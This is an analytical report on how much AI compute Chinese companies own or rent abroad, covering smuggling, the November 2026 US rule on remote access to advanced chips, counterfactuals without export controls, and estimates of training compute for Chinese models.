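Nvidia used to say that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The guilty pleas have since made that general claim untenable. In December 2025, Nvidia said that an internal review had found no sign of diversion involving Megaspeed and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

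Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, but The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Nvidia also argues that smuggling schemes tend not to last, because it gives diverted servers no official support or software updates, as Jacobs noted in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The lack of support and updates probably makes the servers less useful, but buyers in China still paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for some of them.

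After the US tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia on 19 November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

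## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese companies were probably renting between 670,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of American AI chips in the first half of 2026, much of it in Southeast Asia. They openly owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so renting may have nearly doubled the compute they could use. Rented chips don't count toward their share of ownership, because Epoch AI assigns each chip to the cloud company that owns it.

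In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for most large rentals of this kind. Foreign data centres that already had Chinese customers above a set size have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology sent to another country or owner. When a company in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there and only data crosses the border. BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity this way, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

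The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their own data centres abroad, but it did not mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Smuggling accounts for part of those imports, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could legally rent.

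Renting from data centres inside the United States was legal too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies mostly avoided them because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

### Cassia King's estimate

The most explicit attempt to limit the possible size of these rentals comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. She started with all the compute sold and removed what Chinese companies could not be renting:

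- Buyers worldwide acquired about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025.
- Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
- Without the compute that leading American AI developers use, about 11 million remain.
- After she sorted through the smaller buyers that Epoch groups together as "Other", about 9 million remained.

King thinks the amount of computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is probably close to her lower figure of 670,000 H100e, which comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. She considers her higher figure, 9 million H100e, far too high. Chinese companies could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything, and the figure also seems to include chips that cloud companies keep for their own products, such as many of Google's TPUs.

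That is about 7% of the 9 million, and it equals 61% of what Chinese companies openly owned. This is the basis for her statement that a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's total by over 60%. Other shares give very different results:

| Share of the 9 million that Chinese companies rent | Rented compute (H100e) | Increase over 1.1 million (openly owned) | Increase over 1.8 million (with smuggled chips) |
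|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 270,000 | 25% | 15% |
| 7.4% (King's likely figure) | 670,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 11.4% (ChinaTalk's median) | 1,026,000 | 93% | 57% |
| 20% (top of ChinaTalk's range) | 1.8 million | 164% | 100% |

The size of the increase depends nearly as much on the starting total as on the share. King's 60% figure uses a starting total that excludes smuggled chips, and including them lowers the increase to a little over a third.

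In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known cluster and data centre with Chinese customers, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. Its 90% range was 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. King's lower figure includes no such allowance, which may be the main reason it is smaller. The multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate in Epoch's smuggling estimate.

Chinese companies could use about 12% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, counting smuggled chips and King's figure of 670,000 H100e. With ChinaTalk's median in place of King's figure, the share would be about 14%.

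Rented chips made up 37% of China's compute in ChinaTalk's April estimate, but about a fifth in both its November estimate and the Institute for Progress's estimate. The Institute's figure for rented compute is almost the same as ChinaTalk's in April, but the Institute estimates about twice as much compute inside China.

### The deals behind the estimates

ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese renter. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. SemiAnalysis has since described it as Oracle's largest customer. Analysts expected ByteDance and Oracle's biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or about 625,000 H100-equivalents, by the summer of 2026.

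A cluster of that size would account for nearly all of King's 670,000. If Oracle finished it on schedule, Chinese companies were probably renting well over that number by late 2026. ChinaTalk places a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and calls it the biggest variable in its estimate.

Patel said Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

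In the best-documented deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 37,500 H100e at $32,000 each. Chinese companies that bought H20s that year paid about $76,000 for the same arithmetic speed, and had to supply the building and electricity themselves. Tencent got a much better deal for training models, although it will lose access to the B200s when its contract ends.

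Smaller developers rent too. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre. At Tencent's price per chip, the deal would have paid for about 1,900 Blackwells, or 4,700 H100e.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the distance shouldn't matter much for training, since the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and staff in China only have to send the training data and check on progress. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out.

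### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided.

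The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million of total processing performance (TPP). This is the score that BIS already used for single chips, now added up over all the chips concerned. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

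By National Law Review's calculations, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are also enough to exceed the limit. Tencent's deal in Japan is 45 times the limit.

Each part of the provision is broad:

- **Chips.** It covers Nvidia's A100, A800, H100, H800, H200 and Blackwells, and AMD's MI300X and MI325X, among others listed in AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide.
- **Customers.** It applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. A Singapore company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one counts as well.
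- **Data centres.** They can be anywhere outside the United States. If several sites share their work over a network, BIS adds them together.
- **Knowledge.** A seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese customers.

A second provision requires a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

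American cloud companies have no such exemption from the main provision. Oracle can keep bringing chips into Malaysia, but it needs a licence to rent ByteDance more than 758 H100s' worth of them.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

Chinese companies can rent less than the limit without a licence. This won't replace what they stand to lose, because supplying 1 million H100e in amounts just under the limit would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. AnJie Broad notes that the rule is unclear about whether BIS counts a data centre's Chinese customers separately or together. If it counts them together, ten start-ups each renting 100 H100s from the same data centre would exceed the limit.

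There is also an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products, services or content. ByteDance could use it for chips that recommend TikTok videos, if the data centre's owner reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could not also train a chatbot on those chips, because the exception requires that they do nothing else for the Chinese customer.

The rule's largest gap is the United States, because BIS regulates exports and a chip in a Texas data centre has not left the country. Most of King's 9 million H100e are probably in the United States, where 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to use American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. People in the industry told the newspaper that this would be risky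 and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find.

### Existing contracts

The rule does not exempt contracts signed before it. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a kind of transfer, so the operator may need a licence even if the chips never move. Operators that were already above the limit must have the licence by 17 February 2027, AnJie Broad warns, and a pending application is not enough. BIS will judge each application on its merits.

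Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many of these contracts therefore have years left to run. Operators have reason to worry about the deadline because the Commerce Department took months to begin issuing licences for the H200.

BIS also gave a new reading of the 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, a supplier that knowingly shipped chips without a licence to a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer may already have broken the law. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves.

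National Law Review treats this reading as a joke on the industry, since hardly anyone had noticed such a ban in three years. The reading is also hard to reconcile with guidance from May 2026, in which BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice" (Holland & Knight (2026)).

Nvidia seems to have expected something similar. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that earlier in November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Meeting that requirement would be enough to pass the 50% test, but not to comply with the new limit.

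### Moonshot and other developers

Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

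Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The same person thought K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027. The company has dropped its Indonesian deal, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and is looking for more chips to rent in Europe. The rule applies worldwide, so even in Europe Moonshot would need a provider with a licence or many small rentals.

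The forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot is also more exposed to a cutoff than most developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on data centres abroad, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also slowing these companies down by getting better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but it was delayed. Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on these safeguards and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to have an effect sooner than the loss of rented chips,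 because they affect the refinement of existing models. He thinks losing the chips will mainly hurt the large pretraining runs used to build new flagship models.

Companies that build products on existing models will be affected much less. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do rarely need the best chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

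Chinese companies as a whole would lose between a fifth and somewhat over a third of the compute they can use, depending on which of ChinaTalk's estimates is closer. SemiAnalysis's research director, Daniel Nishball, expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". The share of the world's chips that Chinese companies own would stay the same.

### Objections, and the problem of checking

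China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. Cloud companies have been more careful in public. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, said only that it was working to stay compliant. Hindustan Times reported that Aolani's bankers were reconsidering whether to finance the purchase.

Lenders have good reason to hesitate when a data centre borrows against years of expected rent from a Chinese customer. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a missing licence could reduce both the data centre's revenue and the value of its collateral.

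According to WilmerHale, a company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS had exceeded its authority. As evidence, the company could point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough, and then issued the rule without the bill.

Host countries risk losing customers for an industry they have encouraged, but they also have reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

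Those disclosures would help officials find the chips, but not the people using them. A smuggled server has to cross a border, where customs officers may record it, but a rental leaves only a contract and an account, which a Chinese company can open through a subsidiary or a partner in another country. Before November, cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them (CNAS, 2026). ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

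The new rule makes sellers and data centres collect this information, and they may have to show it to BIS. It doesn't create a public count, so estimates of Chinese rentals may stay as uncertain as they are now.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that BIS had supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American technology when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

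The Senate's version covers access through cloud services that rent out computing infrastructure. It applies to users from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. This definition does not depend on where the chips are, so the bill could also cover data centres inside the United States.

The bill had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed its status on 18 November. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

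## Would China own much more without the export controls?

If Chinese companies could have bought any AI chip at the price everyone else paid, they would probably have owned 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, two to three times their actual share. They would still have been far behind American companies, which spend much more.

### What the same budgets would have bought

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents (H100e), roughly 13 times as much as Chinese companies had acquired openly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Smaller budgets therefore account for a factor of seven. The remaining factor of almost two arises because Chinese companies got less compute per dollar, mostly due to the controls.

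If Chinese customers could have bought the same chips at the same prices, their seventh of the spending would have bought them a seventh of the compute. That is 2 million H100e, or about 10% of the world's stock.

Chinese spending has since grown quickly. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis, reported in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, and the rating agency Moody's, reported by Caixin Global (2026).

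| Capital spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu (SemiAnalysis) | over $50 billion | about $100 billion |
| Leading Chinese technology companies (Moody's) | about $65 billion | $140 billion to $165 billion |
| Six largest US hyperscalers (Moody's) | – | over $785 billion |

SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026 looks too low. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year (Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*), and Alibaba and Tencent spent another 132 billion in the third quarter (City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*). That already comes to about $51 billion, and ByteDance alone planned to spend up to $70 billion over the year (Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*).

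According to Moody's, the American companies are spending about five times as much as the Chinese companies in 2026. If the Chinese companies had got as much compute per dollar as the hyperscalers in both years, they would own about 12% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. Their actual share will be about 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Capital spending is a rough measure of chip purchases. It includes warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, and these totals leave out smaller Chinese buyers. Land and construction are cheaper in China, so a Chinese company could spend a larger share of its budget on chips.

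### Repricing the chips China bought

Another way to estimate the effect of the controls is to calculate how much unrestricted compute Chinese companies could have bought with the money they spent on chips. The $17.9 billion they spent on H20s would have bought about 650,000 H100e at the prices other customers paid for H100s and H200s.

Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that a unit of compute costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips as with imported ones. By that estimate, the money spent on Huawei's 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025 would have bought 1.4 to 2.8 million H100e of imported chips. Adding the 180,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that China bought before the H20 gives a total of 2.2 to 3.7 million, or 11% to 17% of the world's stock.

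The lower end is more likely. Huawei's customers paid about $26,000 for a 910C, or around $34,000 per H100e. That is 1.3 times the price of an H100 and 2.3 times the price of the same speed from Blackwell chips.

### China's old share of Nvidia's sales

Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had reached as much as 25%, then fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter after the October 2023 rule. It recovered to about 13% once the H20 went on sale.

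*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) used a Chinese share of 26%. Its figures imply that Nvidia accounts for about 62% of American AI chips by revenue. If Nvidia also accounted for 62% of the compute in American chips sold from 2022 to 2025, it supplied about 12.5 million H100e. A Chinese share of 20% to 26% would have been 2.5 to 3.2 million H100e, or 12% to 15% of the world's stock. If Chinese companies had also bought every Ascend that Huawei made, they would have owned 15% to 19%.

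These figures are probably too high. In the year to January 2025, 26% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers would have been about $27 billion, while Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu together spent only about $35 billion on everything in 2024. The 26% share also dates from before American companies began their large AI build-out. Even in 2022, China may have received a smaller share of the best chips, since Epoch AI assigns it only 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before the controls.

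The estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Basis | China's compute (H100e) | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually acquired openly | 1.1 million | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8% |
| A seventh of the hyperscalers' compute | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Same money spent on unrestricted chips | 2.2 to 3.7 million | 11% to 17% |
| 20% to 26% of Nvidia's chips, without Ascends | 2.5 to 3.2 million | 12% to 15% |
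| 20% to 26% of Nvidia's chips, plus all Ascends | 3.2 to 4.0 million | 15% to 19% |

The shares are calculated on the assumption that any extra chips for China would have meant fewer for other buyers. If manufacturers could have made more chips, China's share would be slightly lower. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have had little reason to smuggle chips, so the controls reduced the compute inside China by less than they reduced open purchases.

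All three methods leave the controls on chipmaking in place. Without those controls, Huawei could have ordered dies from TSMC openly and bought foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies might then have owned many more Ascends, though they would still have had to pay for them.

### Did the chip shortage hold down spending?

Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so estimates based on their actual budgets may be too low. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, thinks the lack of chips is the main reason Chinese cloud companies invest so little.

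Tencent's record supports him. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending fell gradually in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could use chips of its own design and had better access to data centres abroad. Supplies improved in 2026, and Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than the 79 billion it spent in all of 2025.

Other evidence also suggests that demand exceeds supply. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were slow to fill new data-centre space, partly because Chinese and imported chips were both scarce. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AI and cloud revenue would grow faster "as we continue to ramp up our supply", according to AP's *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026).

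But McGuire's explanation is incomplete. Chinese capital spending roughly doubled in 2026 while most of the controls were still in force, and the American lead in spending shrank. In December 2025, McGuire had cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending would hardly grow and that American companies would be investing nine times as much by 2027.

Money is now becoming a limit too. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left from operations after capital spending) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it was minus 34.5 billion yuan at Alibaba and minus 69 billion at Tencent.

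The American hyperscalers' free cash flow has also fallen sharply, but they can borrow more easily. Five of them raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares. Alibaba, for example, announced a share sale of about $10 billion in August.

### A tenth of the revenue

Chinese AI companies also earn much less from AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading ones had about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The annualised figures appear in 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*:

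| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out what AI contributes to advertising and other products.

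Chinese AI subscriptions cost less than American ones, but the share of Chinese users who pay is not unusually low. A Z.AI chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. About 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps were paying customers in 2025, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT.

Chinese developers also give up much of their pricing power by publishing their models' weights, which lets other companies run the models and sell access to them. Within a day of Z.AI releasing GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, 12 competitors were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Z.AI's share of the model's use there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

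Low AI revenue matters most for start-ups. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with profits from advertising, shopping and games, but Moonshot and Z.AI depend on investors. Chinese AI start-ups raised about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

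The chip shortage explains some of the revenue gap, since a company can't sell compute it doesn't have. But more chips wouldn't by themselves raise subscription prices or stop competitors from selling access to open models.

### Electricity is not the limit

China has enough electricity and data-centre space for many more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's data centres have a capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. About 20 gigawatts more are under construction or planned. Three million H200s would draw 2.1 gigawatts at 700 watts each, or about 4 gigawatts if the rest of the servers and the cooling doubled the total.

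Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips provide 10% to 30% as much compute per unit of power as imported chips, so they need three to ten times as much electricity for the same work. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it has surplus renewable power, especially in rural areas. Developers plan nearly 90 data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), although some people doubt that such remote sites will be useful.

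### Did the controls hand Huawei a protected market?

Nvidia argues that the controls have backfired. In August 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned of a "permanent loss of an opportunity" for American industry (Liao, 2023, *US Chip Industry Faces Permanent Loss of Opportunity in China*). Jensen Huang has long complained that the controls encourage the growth of Chinese alternatives (Fortune, 2025). If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and its rivals, which gain experience with large customers and revenue to invest.

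Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of it before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected about 8% in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* reports that Huawei roughly matched Nvidia in 2025 and was heading for about 50% of the market.

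Nvidia's share is larger in other counts. By number of chips, it had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025 and Huawei had 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper cards may explain part of the difference.

Export controls are not the only reason for the fall, particularly in 2026, when Washington approved far more H200s than Beijing would let in.

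Chinese chipmakers can also gain market share without filling the gap Nvidia left. The research firm TrendForce expects them to ship 83% more high-end chips in 2026 and take nearly 90% of the market. Chinese companies supplied roughly 1.6 million chips in 2025, so that growth would bring them to about 3 million. The whole market would then be about 3.3 million chips, down from 4 million.

### The reply that production is the limit

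McGuire and IFP both argue that selling American chips would not hold Huawei back. Huawei already can't make enough chips for its customers. H200s would mostly go to companies that couldn't get Ascends, and blocking the sales would not enable Huawei to make more Ascends.

McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even if Huawei met the most generous production forecasts. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation when McGuire wrote.

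Three million H200s equal 3 million H100 equivalents, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. They would raise China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of that year by almost six percentage points, to between 10% and 11%.

The chips would also cost about $81 billion at $27,000 each, around half of what Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest in 2026. Chinese companies might have struggled to find that much money, although they ordered more than 2 million H200s.

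IFP modelled sales of the B30A, a proposed Chinese version of Nvidia's Blackwell with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If China bought B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, the United States would acquire four times as much. IFP's figures imply that China would then get about 16% of the compute added worldwide that year, up from about 2%.

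### Would Beijing favour Chinese chips anyway?

IFP also argues that, whatever Washington did, Beijing would keep a market for Huawei, for example by restricting the use of American chips in critical infrastructure. A five-year plan reported in June 2026 fits this view, as China intends to spend about $295 billion on data centres, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips (Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026)).

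McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and IFP predicted that such restrictions would be short-lived or reduced. But Beijing restricted even the much better H200. That makes it harder to argue that American sales could have kept China dependent on Nvidia, and it means that lifting the American controls now might add much less to China's compute than the estimates above suggest.

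Nvidia's supporters can argue that the controls made Beijing so protective. This argument has some merit, given how often Washington has changed the rules. But Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks China would pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there. The two explanations are hard to separate because the United States began restricting Huawei in 2019, well before the AI chip controls.

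A protected market could help Chinese chipmakers even while they can't make more chips. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more, and customers who can't get Nvidia chips have to adapt their software to Chinese ones. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and expects Chinese chips to supply most of its new AI processors from 2027, according to Fong's *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*.

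However, government money makes those sales less important. State-backed investors provide 47% of the investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Chinese chipmakers would probably have had substantial support even if they had been competing with Nvidia.

The backfire argument will matter more if China overcomes its manufacturing problems. Better software and loyal customers don't help Huawei make more Ascends while memory is scarce, but they would help it sell them once it could make millions more, perhaps around 2030. IFP proposes tightening the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, including a complete ban on exporting immersion lithography machines to China, so that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the extra demand.

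## What can Chinese developers train with this compute?

In three months, a tenth of the AI chips that Chinese companies openly own could do about 11 times the computation used to train Kimi K3, the flagship model Moonshot released in July 2026. But China's chips are divided among many companies, and most are probably serving users or running experiments. On broad tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six or seven months earlier.

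### From chips to training runs

The total arithmetic in a training run is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and 35% of their peak speed goes into the model's calculations. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run comes to:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 2.7 × 10^26 operations

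At 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, the total would be 2.3 × 10^26. Training in 8-bit numbers instead would double the peak speed, and would also double the total if utilisation stayed the same.

Outsiders use a different formula to estimate how much compute a finished model needed:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to produce the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this formula to Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

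The estimates for LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3 below are Cunningham's, and the others come from Epoch AI. The last column shows how long each run would take on the 100,000 H100e in the example.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | Days on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3 |
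| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 167 |

Some of these figures are little better than guesses. Epoch labels its estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained Kimi K3 on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat-2.0. Epoch has no estimates for the leading American models of 2026, which may have needed much more compute than GPT-5.

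All the chips that Chinese companies openly own, about 1.1 million H100e, could together do roughly 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. In theory, that is enough to train Grok 4 six times.

### Why no developer can use the national total

The chips belong to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Huawei, state telecom companies and many others, which keep them in different data centres. They also come from several designers, and Cunningham points out that each designer's chips use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makes. Companies can still use different makes for different jobs, such as Ascends for the main training run and other chips for experiments.

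Even a cluster built from a single type of chip would have to be very large to reach 100,000 H100e. It would need about 130,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, 290,000 of its 910Bs or 670,000 of Nvidia's H20s. That many H20s would be nearly half the total Nvidia sold in China.

Developers also use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Developers also need compute to serve paying customers, which leaves less for model development.

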